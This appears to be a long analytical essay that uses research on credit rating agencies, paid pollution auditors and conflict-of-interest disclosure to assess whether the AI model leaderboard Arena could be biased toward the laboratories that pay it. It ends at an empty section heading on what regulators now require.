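A hypothetical rater has ten clients, each paying $5 million a year. It looks five years ahead, so it has $250 million to lose, assuming it has no costs and values future dollars the same as today's. One client threatens to withhold a year's fees unless the rater does it a favour. The rater estimates a 4% chance that the favour would be discovered and end its business.

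| Invented case | Gain from the favour | Chance of exposure | Income at risk | Expected loss | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal clients | $5m | 4% | $250m | $10m | Yes |
| One client pays $20m of the $50m | $20m | 4% | $250m | $10m | No |
| Ten equal clients, one-year horizon | $5m | 4% | $50m | $2m | No |
| Ten equal clients, exposure less likely | $5m | 1% | $250m | $2.5m | No |
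| $20m client, plus $75m a year from other business | $20m | 4% | $625m | $25m | Yes |

A client can also threaten to leave for good. The rater then compares losing that client's fees over the whole period with the chance of losing all its clients' fees over the same period, so the length of the period no longer matters. Honesty is more profitable only if the chance of exposure is greater than the client's share of income. That chance would have to exceed 10% even for the rater with ten equal clients, and 40% for the one with the $20 million client.

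The last row of the table is close to the central result of *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009), which is that reputation restrains a rater only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. The rater earns none of this other income by being lenient, but could lose it if caught.

A model described in the survey *Credit Rating Industry* (Jeon and Lovo 2013) has two types of rater, one that is always honest and one that lies when lying is profitable. The public cannot tell which type a rater is, and revises its opinion as the investments it rated succeed or fail. The better a rater's reputation, the more it can charge for a high grade. An opportunistic rater whose main business is complex products sometimes inflates its grades even while building a reputation, and always does so once its reputation is good enough. A long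 record of honesty is therefore weaker evidence of future honesty than it seems, because a rater planning to profit from inflated grades later would want the same record.

Cole and Cooley argue instead that reputation keeps ratings sound, and they call much of the regulatory concern about issuers paying for ratings "a distraction". The disagreement is partly empirical, because it depends on how much income is at stake and how soon lies are discovered. But rating agencies may also have had less to lose than the reputation argument assumes. Regulators required many investors to hold highly rated bonds, so issuers needed ratings whether or not anyone believed them. Jeon and Lovo note that the main agencies stayed powerful even after their reputations had collapsed. No such regulation creates demand for Arena's ranking, so if people stop believing it, AI laboratories have no reason to advertise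 their place in it.

### Honest raters and biased ratings

In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) model raters who always report their findings honestly and whose errors are as likely to be too low as too high. The issuer collects several ratings and chooses which to publish.

Suppose an investment deserves 70 out of 100, and three honest raters give it 64, 70 and 76. The average is right, but the issuer publishes only the 76, a practice called rating shopping. Issuers have more reason to do this with complex products, because raters disagree more about them. If the grades were 50, 70 and 90, the public would see the 90. An investor who knew how many grades the issuer had collected could allow for the bias, but trusting investors treat the published grade as if it were the only one.

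Competition can then do harm. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, a single honest rater whose signals are right 90% of the time gives a bad investment a good grade in 10% of cases. With two such raters, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. The issuer publishes the good grade and hides the other, and trusting investors buy too much. Bolton and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, one honest rater serves the market better than two, although two could in principle provide more information.

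This argument concerns issuers shopping for ratings more than raters lying. A second good grade is worth less to an issuer than the first, so each of two competing raters can charge less for a lie than a monopolist could. Two honest raters also do better than one dishonest rater. In the model, however, competition can make a dishonest market honest only when few investors are trusting, which is when investors need the least protection.

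At Arena, a provider brings several variants to one rater instead of one product to several raters, but luck adds to the best variant's lead in the same way. Laboratories can also shop among raters by choosing which benchmarks to include in a launch announcement. Arena limits this for released models because it publishes their scores whether or not the provider likes them.

### Arena has no grade to sell

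Credit analysts can adjust a grade before anyone sees it, but Arena's staff cannot simply write a model's score in the text ranking, because the score comes from users' votes. To favour a model there, someone would have to tamper with the sampling, the filters or the rules, which would leave lasting records. This protects Arena well against the kind of lie in Bolton's model, but not against ratings shopping, which can happen even when the rater is honest.

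Arena's fees also seem safer than those of the rating agencies. Customers pay for a volume of testing, and no public evidence suggests that they pay more for a good result. One of Jeon and Lovo's conditions for reputation to work is that a rater must not earn much more from a high rating than from a low one. Bolton and colleagues recommend that issuers pay before they learn the grade. They warn that this doesn't stop issuers from shopping for ratings, and that regulators would also have to make raters publish every grade an issuer had paid for. Arena has something like upfront payment, but no such publication rule for unreleased variants.

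Even if Arena charges a fixed fee, a laboratory unhappy with its ranking can buy less testing the next year, and Arena's staff know this. But laboratories also have a reason to want accurate work, because they use the private results to improve their models, and a flattering report on a weak model would waste their money. Arena therefore earns income that depends on accuracy, even from the companies it ranks.

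Arena's private feedback and public ranking are different products, so a laboratory could want accurate feedback while also wanting the ranking to favour its models. It might also keep buying the feedback after the ranking had lost its credibility, in which case Arena would have less to lose from a biased ranking than its total revenue suggests. Businesses that pay Arena for help choosing between models would be a better safeguard, because they gain nothing from a ranking that favours a laboratory. How much of Arena's revenue comes from them is unknown.

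In some models, a rater can also grade companies that have not paid. Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia (2013) found that unfavourable unpaid grades improve a rater's reputation, by showing investors that it resists inflation, and let it charge more, because issuers fear a bad grade if they refuse to buy. Arena ranks every eligible public model, whether or not its developer is a customer. Readers could therefore see low scores for non-customers as a sign of independence, while the laboratories concerned could see them as pressure. There is no sign that Arena uses low scores as a threat, and such a threat would be hard to carry out because the scores come from votes.

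### A few large clients who are also rivals

Bolton and colleagues found that a rater is more tempted to inflate grades for clients that come back often or bring larger deals. The leading laboratories probably do both at Arena. Frenkel (2015), in *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation*, adds that in a market with few issuers, a rater may build a reputation among investors for being credible and a private one among issuers for being lenient. If the rater had thousands of small clients, a reputation for leniency would benefit it much less.

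Suppose, purely for illustration, that being caught favouring a customer would halve Arena's $3.1 billion valuation. A favour worth $10 million would then pay only if the chance of exposure were below about 0.6%. But suppose a customer that provided a fifth of the revenue threatened to leave for good. If the valuation fell in proportion, losing that customer would cost shareholders $620 million, and giving in would pay at any chance of exposure below 40%. The high valuation therefore discourages small favours for money, but it also makes losing a large customer more costly. It is less of a restraint on an investor who expects to sell its shares before any favour comes to light.

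Arena, however, ranks models, so it cannot be lenient to everyone. A rating agency can please two companies by giving their bonds the same undeserved top grade. Adding 20 points to every model's score would leave Arena's ranking unchanged, while adding them only to one laboratory's models would push its rivals down. Several of those rivals are also Arena's customers and have experts who know how their own models perform. Arena would therefore find it hard to build a private reputation for leniency, because its clients lose when it favours their competitors.

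This can change the result in the earlier table. The hypothetical rater with a one-year horizon gained $5 million from a favour and had an expected loss of $2 million. Suppose the favour moves its client past two other clients, each of which has a 40% chance of noticing and taking its $5 million elsewhere. The expected loss rises by $4 million to $6 million, which exceeds the $5 million gain, so the rater makes more money by being honest.

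The protection depends on who gets overtaken. If the two rivals are a university and a small company that buys nothing, the extra $4 million disappears. Large laboratories may also all like a rule that allows unlimited private testing, since they have the staff and spare models to use it, and it mainly disadvantages providers that test little. New categories add first places without taking an existing one from anybody. Rivalry between customers therefore guards well against a secret favour to one of them but poorly against rules that suit them as a group.

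Publishing the rules does not remove the conflict of interest. Jeon and Lovo describe models in which a rater commits to a method in advance and then follows it. The rater still chooses the method that earns it the most. Where issuers know their own weaknesses, that method is usually somewhat imprecise, because a perfectly accurate rater would attract only strong clients and a useless one could not charge anyone. Arena's open formula proves that staff apply the stated calculation, but not that they would have chosen the same sampling or testing rules if laboratories were not paying.

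### No default proves a ranking wrong

The reputation argument depends most on the chance that a false rating will be exposed, which is also where Arena differs most from a bond rater. A default happens publicly on a known date, and Bolton and colleagues assume that it always reveals a lie, though they admit this is somewhat extreme. If Arena ranks the second-best model first, no comparable event exposes the error. Users who switch to that model will get answers almost as good, and a reader who disagrees with the ranking may just have different tastes.

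In Elamin's *Believe Only What You See*, a rater's honesty depends on whether its ratings can ever be verified. If they can't, the model has no outcome in which the rater reveals what it knows, however patient it is. If there is any chance of verification, a sufficiently patient rater will tell the whole truth. Arena's ratings can be checked to some extent. Anyone can try a released model, which is how users noticed the gap between the two versions of Llama 4 Maverick. Researchers can also collect new votes, and employees can leak information.

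The larger the favour, the more likely it is to be exposed. By the rough formula for confidence intervals, an outsider would need about 185 battles against equal opponents to measure a model's score to within 50 points, and about 18,500 to measure it to within 5. Google's two leading models were 3 points apart in November 2026, so a favour too small for most outsiders to detect could decide first place. Concern for its reputation should therefore deter Arena from large distortions much more than from small ones.

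*Credit Ratings and Market Information* (Piccolo and Shapiro, 2022) found that trading in credit risk disciplines bond raters, because prices give the public a second measure of that risk and make rating errors easier to see. Arena mostly lacks this check. Other AI benchmarks and paying customers' choices offer something similar, but they measure different things. A model can place first on Arena and fifth on a coding test without either result being wrong, so Arena can usually explain away a disagreement.

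A rater's wish to look accurate can distort its ratings when the truth is hard to establish. In a model by the economist Mariano, which Jeon and Lovo summarise, a rater that is unsure of its own evidence ignores it and reports what everyone already expects. This is little threat to a count of votes, but it matters more for Arena's newer indexes, where staff write the criteria and an AI model applies them. Staff might revise the criteria if a famous laboratory's model ranked near the bottom, because that result would raise doubts about the method, but they would not recheck a result that put the model near the top.

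Arena also faces pressure from its voters. *Seller paid Ratings*, a 2022 paper, treats a rater as a platform that must attract buyers as well as the sellers who pay it. Arena similarly needs visitors to vote. But a bond buyer who is misled loses money, while many of Arena's visitors come to use good models for free and lose nothing if the ranking is slightly wrong. They may keep voting long after careful readers have stopped believing the results. The paper also suggests requiring credit raters to disclose their fees, as underwriters of securities already must. If Arena disclosed what each customer pays, outsiders could replace the invented shares of income in these calculations with real ones.

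## Experiments on paid judges and on disclosure

In the economists' models, a rater's honesty depends on who pays it and on the chance that someone will expose a lie. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers changed both for real auditors and measured the effects. Laboratory experiments have tested whether people who mean to judge fairly still favour whoever hired them, and whether telling the public about a conflict of interest helps. The models mostly leave out these two questions.

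### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered yearly environmental audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, and report to the state's pollution control board. The board could disqualify auditors for false reports, but hardly anyone trusted the results. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some measurements.

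Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the board at 473 plants. They left about half under the usual system and randomly chose the rest for a reformed one, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
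- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also took measurements at some of the plants under the usual system, so the researchers could compare reports with measurements in both groups.

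| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles, but the engineers found that 59% of plants exceeded it. The auditors were apparently inventing figures low enough to pass and high enough to look plausible. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though the auditors' readings still clustered just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it) more than the engineers' did.

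Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Almost all of the drop was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The board seldom closed a plant or cut off its power unless it was far over the limit, so other plants had little to fear from an honest report. The size of the drop is uncertain because a few control plants had extreme readings, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate.

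Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they audited a plant in the reformed group. The reform therefore changed how firms behaved, and did not just attract more honest ones.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes caused the improvement. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and the changes reinforce one another. An auditor given only higher pay could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. One who faced checks but depended on plants for business would still profit from a reputation for leniency. There is some weaker evidence on individual changes. At the reformed plants, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy pay began. Auditors also became more accurate at control plants after the engineers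 had rechecked one of their clients. But the researchers did not randomise the timing of the accuracy pay, so something else that changed at the start of the second year could explain the jump.

Gujarat then adopted only part of the package. The board introduced random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015 but still had no on-site rechecks in 2019, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the study. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor the board's officials can choose the assignments. India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 also use random allocation, according to the tax and legal site TaxTMI. Policy Circle argues in *Environment Audit Rules 2025* that the country still needs pooled fees and repeat audits. The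 80% reduction came from the whole package, so random assignment alone would probably achieve less.

### Judges who lean without meaning to

Gujarat's auditors must often have known that their figures were false. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) were more concerned with professionals who do not notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. They call the process "moral seduction". It would be harder to stop than fraud, because the threat of punishment does little to deter people who believe they are being fair.

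Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five accounting problems that the rules did not clearly settle. They told half of the auditors to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half to imagine that an outside investor had hired them. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. The auditors' own valuations leaned the same way, but the researchers did not consider that difference statistically significant.

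The 8-point gap appeared even though the cases were imaginary and no auditor stood to gain anything. The auditors also had reason to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a criminal conviction, and the consent form had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title. However, the experiment had no neutral group, so some of the gap could come from extra caution on the investor's behalf rather than leniency towards the company.

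In a second experiment, 112 members of the public played buyers, sellers and their agents in the sale of a company. Each agent first advised a buyer or seller, then privately estimated the company's value, and earned a $3 bonus if the estimate was within $3 million of an expert panel's. Despite the bonus, sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents $9.8 million, compared with the experts' $14 million. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

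Moore and colleagues expected money to increase the bias. They paid some agents a flat fee, some according to the deal they helped to reach, and some with the chance of future business from the client. These differences had no significant effect on the agents' private estimates. In a third experiment, all agents got a flat fee and some got to know their clients first, which also made no significant difference. These null results are weak evidence because each combination of role and condition had only nine or ten agents. The bias towards the client appeared in both experiments, but Moore and colleagues admit that agents may have wanted their private answers to match what they had already said in public.

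They conclude that removing the partisan role may be the only cure. The results from Gujarat give some reason to be more hopeful, since auditors there became far more accurate once their incentives changed. But the reform also stopped plants from choosing their auditors, which weakened the tie between them. A pollution reading also has a correct value that an engineer can check within days, which may not be true of a disputed point of accounting.

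### When advisers disclose

Disclosure is a popular remedy because it is cheap and leaves the business unchanged. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that it can do harm. Cain describes the experiment in detail in a dissertation of the same name. Of the 147 students who took part, some acted as advisers and the rest as estimators, whose task was to guess the value of coins in six jars. Advisers could examine each jar closely, while estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away, after reading an adviser's suggestion.

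The estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed high. In one of the groups with this conflict, the estimator saw a note on how the adviser was paid, in large bold type directly under the adviser's suggestion. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Advisers' pay | Average advice | Advice above the adviser's own private estimate |
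|---|---|---|
| For accurate guesses, disclosed | $16.48 | less than $1 |
| For high guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| For high guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | more than $7 |

Disclosure thus more than doubled the exaggeration. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected the estimators to discount their advice, or because they felt free to mislead people who had been warned. The estimators did discount the advice, but too little.

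In another experiment, Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer 50% too high or too low. They warned some students that whoever supplied the suggestion wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The students' answers shifted strongly toward the suggestions, and the warnings had no significant effect. Evidently, people who know that a number is biased still don't know how far to move away from it.

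Other researchers have not always found that disclosure does harm. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) found deceptive advice and mistrust equally common with and without it. Advisers did not consider deception more acceptable after disclosure, which counts against the idea that disclosing a conflict eases an adviser's conscience. The doubling in the original experiment may be a poor guide to the usual effect, because each group had only about 20 advisers. Both studies found that disclosure failed to protect the people receiving the advice.

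The effects of disclosure also depend on the setting. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy studied advisers who had reputations to protect and gave information about coin jars. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) accept that feedback, sanctions and professional norms might reduce the harm. But they argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Bias is much harder to detect in a doctor or analyst who honestly holds a biased opinion.

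Recipients can also misread a disclosure as a sign of honesty. Taha and Petrocelli (2015), in *Disclosures About Disclosures*, found that people discounted advice more when the adviser added that the law required the disclosure. Recipients can make the opposite mistake too. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, ran six experiments in which the advice was good, and found that advisers still faced a "disclosure penalty".

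*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it side by side with unbiased advice. The comparison gave them some idea of the size of the bias, which a warning alone had not.

### Where bias could enter a ranking by votes

Arena's votes are blind and unpaid, so these experiments give no reason to distrust them. Any bias towards customers would have to come from staff decisions, such as where to set a filter or when a preliminary score has "enough" fresh votes.

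Those decisions resemble the accounting problems more than the pollution readings, because the rules allow several defensible answers. If Arena's staff favoured customers as much as the auditors favoured clients, a customer would get about one extra favourable decision in every 12 borderline requests. The comparison is loose, though, because Arena's customers, unlike an auditor's clients, compete for the same places in the ranking.

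The experiments apply more directly to the Alignment Index, because Arena's staff write its criteria. An employee who has spent months helping a laboratory improve its model might sincerely prefer criteria that suit that laboratory. Moore and colleagues' results support keeping people who advise or sell to laboratories away from writing the criteria. A bonus for fairness would probably achieve less, as it did for the agents in the experiments.

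Arena could also change what its staff know when they decide. *Mis-Nudging Morality* reports that other experimenters have reduced self-serving behaviour by changing the order in which people receive information. Staff could choose a filter's threshold before seeing which models it would move, or review a disputed case with the models' names hidden. Neither step would stop them from adopting a rule that suits large laboratories in general, because they could predict that effect without seeing any names.

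The Gujarat experiment supports combining outside checks with pay that the rated companies don't control. Its random assignment of auditors has no obvious counterpart here, since only Arena produces the Arena ranking. But the laboratories could pay into a common fund for the public ranking, so that none of them could threaten that part of Arena's income. Arena would still need outside checks, because it would depend on the laboratories for income from paid evaluations.

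An outsider who checked Arena by repeating the votes would need thousands of battles to detect a small error. Inspecting staff decisions would take less work. An inspector with the raw votes could undo a filter and recalculate the scores exactly. If inspectors re-examined a random 20% of decisions, as the engineers did with pollution readings, they would have an 89% chance of examining at least one of ten biased decisions. They would still have to recognise the bias, which is harder with a judgement than with a pollution reading.

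The coin-jar result is less of a worry for Arena because its scores are based on votes, so staff cannot raise them directly as the advisers raised their suggestions. Staff could still feel freer to bend a rule after disclosing who pays Arena. If the ranking marked customers with a symbol, readers would also have to guess how many points to subtract, and some would subtract points from a fair score.

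With a dated customer list, researchers could measure the bias instead of guessing at it. The side-by-side experiment suggests showing ordinary readers two scores when a model launches, the published one and one calculated only from votes cast after the release. The gap between them would estimate how much luck in private testing had added to the published score, but it would not show any favour that affected both scores.

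## The record of credit rating agencies

Investors once paid for credit ratings. John Moody introduced the first ones in 1909 and sold them in a printed volume (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, *The Value of Ratings*, 2024). Selling ratings to investors worked only if the buyers didn't share them. Agencies began charging issuers instead in the early 1970s, just as cheap photocopying was making sharing hard to prevent, according to *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011). Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974. By 2008 S&P was charging companies up to 0.0425% of a bond's value, or up to $212,500 for a $500 million bond.

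Regulators made ratings hard to avoid. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) gives several examples. In 1991 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, limited how much lower-rated short-term debt a money market fund could hold. Insurers had to set aside capital unless they held highly rated bonds. Ratings counted only if they came from agencies the SEC recognised, and recognition was hard to get. IBCA, a British agency, reportedly sought full recognition from 1988 until it merged with Fitch in 1997. Issuers therefore had to buy ratings from a handful of companies.

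### When S&P began charging issuers

For four years, until July 1974, Moody's charged bond issuers for ratings while S&P charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. At first, Moody's tended to rate a bond higher than S&P did. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the gap disappeared. A change in the economy could not easily explain this, because it would have affected both agencies' ratings.

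S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. The increase lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved it $51,000 a year in 1974. Ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) argues that a contract with the issuer should give an agency more private information. It found that after the switch to issuer-pay, issuer-paid agencies became better and earlier predictors of default relative to investor-paid ones. Better information could explain part of the increase that Jiang and colleagues measured, but it is a weaker explanation for why only the issuers with the most at stake gained, unless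 the agency also learned most about those issuers.

### Ratings above what the model allowed

Many of the ratings that failed in the financial crisis were for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO buys a pool of debts, often including mortgage-backed securities, and raises the money by selling slices of the pool, called tranches. Losses reach the bottom tranche first and the top one last. The issuer wants the top tranche to be as large as possible, because that tranche usually gets the best rating, AAA, and so pays the least interest.

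Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, using data from one of the three main agencies. They compared the share of each CDO that could be AAA under the agency's model with the share that the agency actually rated AAA. The agency's adjustments were upward 84% of the time and added an average of 12.1 percentage points to the AAA share.

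The agency's adjustments most helped the CDOs that did worst in the model. In the bottom fifth, the model allowed an average AAA share of 42.6%, and the agency raised it to 69.4%. In the top fifth, where the share was about 85%, the agency changed almost nothing. The CDOs that the agency adjusted most suffered worse downgrades, a finding that Griffin and Tang kept in the version published in 2012. Those CDOs should have held up well if analysts had been correcting the model with good information.

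The agency also did not meet its own standard for AAA. Before April 2007, only 1.4% of the AAA tranches met its stated limit on the chance of default, and more than nine in ten met only the limit for AA, the next grade down. Because each tranche gets a single grade, one that is too large fails the AAA test as a whole. Griffin and Tang estimate that these tranches would have averaged BBB, the lowest investment grade, if the agency had followed its model and its limits.

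This is strong evidence of leniency but weaker evidence that fees caused it, because the agency charged issuers for all these ratings. *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) comes closer to testing the effect of fees. It compares two departments of one agency that had different financial incentives, one that rated new CDOs and one that monitored them afterwards. The rating department made more favourable assumptions. Changes in the pool of debts, the time between the two departments' reports and the market's collapse in 2007 did not explain the difference. The CDOs that benefited most from the favourable assumptions were more likely to lose their ratings later.

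### What insiders said

Former employees of Moody's blamed commercial pressure. Kedia and colleagues cite testimony to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Eric Kolchinsky, a former managing director, said that Moody's had once resembled a university department but had come to value "revenues at all costs". Another witness, Mark Froeba, said that compliant analysts received promotions, bonuses and stock options. According to the Financial Times, Jerome Fons, a former director, told Congress in 2008 that management turned increasingly to "maximising revenues" after Moody's went public in 2000.

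The SEC also examined more than two million of the agencies' emails. In the best-known one, an analyst worried that a model missed half of a deal's risk, but added that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Few of the emails were as damaging. S&P's president told Congress in October 2008 that the SEC had found no evidence that S&P compromised its standards to please issuers. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) notes that S&P and Moody's later settled with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage-backed securities.

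The testimony shows how a company could lower its standards without ordering anyone to falsify a rating, although former employees can have grievances and investigators pick the worst emails. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Kedia and colleagues cite, one manager quadrupled Moody's share of a mortgage market after firing or transferring nearly all the analysts in the group. Their replacements were willing to use a new and possibly laxer method. At Arena, the equivalent would be a manager who chose which employees set the vote filters or wrote the criteria for the Alignment Index.

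### How much was honest error?

*Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) puts much of the blame on models that underestimated how many borrowers would default together in a downturn. Suppose, for example, that a pool has 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and the top tranche loses money only if more than 15 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance that the top tranche loses money is about 1 in 27,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance of a recession, and each loan has a 32% chance of default in a recession and a 2% chance otherwise. Each loan's overall chance of default is still 5%, but the chance that the top tranche loses money is now about 1 in 10.

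The data could also have been wrong, because lax lending and fraud made some mortgages look safer than they were. Agencies made programming errors when rating at least one related product. A US Senate subcommittee's 2011 report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, blamed inaccurate models and competitive pressure.

Issuers also paid for corporate bond ratings, which held up much better, so payment alone cannot explain the failure. Moody's data summarised by the Review of Finance show that 0.51% of A-rated corporate bonds defaulted, compared with 26.97% of A-rated structured products, the group that includes CDOs. But a faulty model cannot explain why an agency usually gave better ratings than its own model did. By Griffin and Tang's figures, the model alone accounted for about 61% of the AAA share even in the bottom fifth of CDOs. Honest error could therefore have produced most of the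 bad AAA ratings, and leniency could have added to them among the weakest deals.

### Competition from Fitch and from investor-paid agencies

Becker and Milbourn tested whether competition improves ratings. Fitch's share of bond ratings in the typical industry grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, and it grew faster in some industries than in others. S&P's and Moody's ratings rose more where Fitch gained more. An increase of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share was associated with a one-step upgrade (from A− to A, for instance) for about one company in five. Controlling for each company's finances and fixed characteristics reduced the estimate to one in nine.

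Ratings also became less informative. Companies with a speculative rating from S&P were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with an investment-grade rating when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition reduced the future profits from a good reputation, so the two older agencies had less reason to protect their reputations.

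Other researchers repeated the test in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) and found no link between Fitch's share and higher ratings once they allowed for unobserved differences between industries. Results for government debt are also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* reports that S&P's and Moody's ratings rose after Fitch gained market share but fell after DBRS, another rival, gained share. The evidence of pressure from rivals is more direct for CDOs. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that agencies adjusted their ratings upward when a competitor used more lenient assumptions.

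A rival with a different source of income may improve an agency's ratings. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, used data on 588 companies from 1999 to 2011 to study what happened when Egan-Jones, which charged investors, began rating companies that S&P already rated. S&P's ratings became three times more responsive to changes in credit risk, according to a summary by the CFA Institute (2014). S&P seems to have reacted only where Egan-Jones gave a lower rating than its own, which suggests that S&P feared looking too generous and was not simply copying its rival.

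Investor-paid ratings are not clearly better than issuer-paid ones. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) found that Moody's, which issuers pay, identified default risk later than Rapid Ratings, which charged subscribers, and ranked companies by risk less accurately. But *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared two other issuer-paid agencies, S&P and Fitch, with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. It found that S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. Each agency's standards seem to have mattered at least as much as who paid it.

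Some investors must hold highly rated bonds but want high interest, so they too gain when a risky bond gets a good rating. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, which investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds that paid more interest. Similarly, a business that paid Arena for help in choosing between models might want a high rank for the model it had already committed to using.

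### Moody's shareholders and the companies they owned

Long before the crisis, regulators worried about who owned rating agencies. In 1984 Security Pacific Bank wanted to buy Duff and Phelps, then the fourth-largest agency. The Federal Reserve ruled that Duff and Phelps would have to stop issuing public ratings if the sale went ahead, because the bank would in effect be rating its own borrowers.

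Moody's became a listed company in October 2000. Over the next ten years, the investment company Berkshire Hathaway owned an average of 16.4% of it, and Davis Selected Advisors, a fund manager, owned an average of 6.9%. Both also held shares in companies that Moody's rated. Kedia and colleagues counted a company as related to Moody's if it had made up at least 0.25% of either shareholder's portfolio in each of the previous four quarters. They compared Moody's and S&P's first ratings of 9,550 bonds issued between 2001 and 2010.

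Relative to S&P, Moody's rated the related companies' bonds 0.467 steps higher than other bonds with similar characteristics. A full step saved the issuer of an average bond about $400,000 a year in interest, so the average difference was worth nearly $190,000 a year. When both agencies made the same downgrade to a related company's bond, Moody's made it 71 days later than S&P, but there was no such delay for upgrades.

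The researchers found no sign of favourable treatment of the same companies before Moody's was listed, which suggests that the higher ratings did not simply reflect Berkshire's skill at picking sound companies. Nor did the higher ratings go with a lower expected rate of default, as would be expected if Moody's knew more about companies that its shareholders owned. The gap was larger for bigger and longer-held stakes, for Berkshire than for Davis, and for bonds near the boundary of investment grade, where a better rating is worth most.

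*Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2014) had already found that after going public, Moody's became more lenient than S&P towards issuers in general. The shareholder effect was additional to this general leniency, because the later study compared related bonds with unrelated ones. The published version of that study, *Large shareholders and credit ratings* (Kedia and colleagues, 2017), also found the effect when comparing Moody's with Fitch, but found only weak evidence that S&P favoured the owners of its parent company. A later preprint, *Unveiling Rating Bias through Synthetic Controls*, used a different method and also found inflated ratings for companies linked to Berkshire.

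Moody's denied the charge, telling the Financial Times that "coincidental ownership" of its shares had "absolutely no bearing" on its ratings. In April 2009, it had cut Berkshire's own top rating by two steps, as McIntyre (2009) reported in *Buffett & Berkshire*. That well-publicised downgrade shows that Berkshire's influence had limits, though a single case doesn't rule out an average bias of half a step.

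No one has shown that either shareholder asked for a favour. Neither would have needed to, because any analyst could look up their large holdings. The same is true to some extent at Arena, where staff can read in the news that Lightspeed, for example, led a funding round for Anthropic.

### What regulators now require

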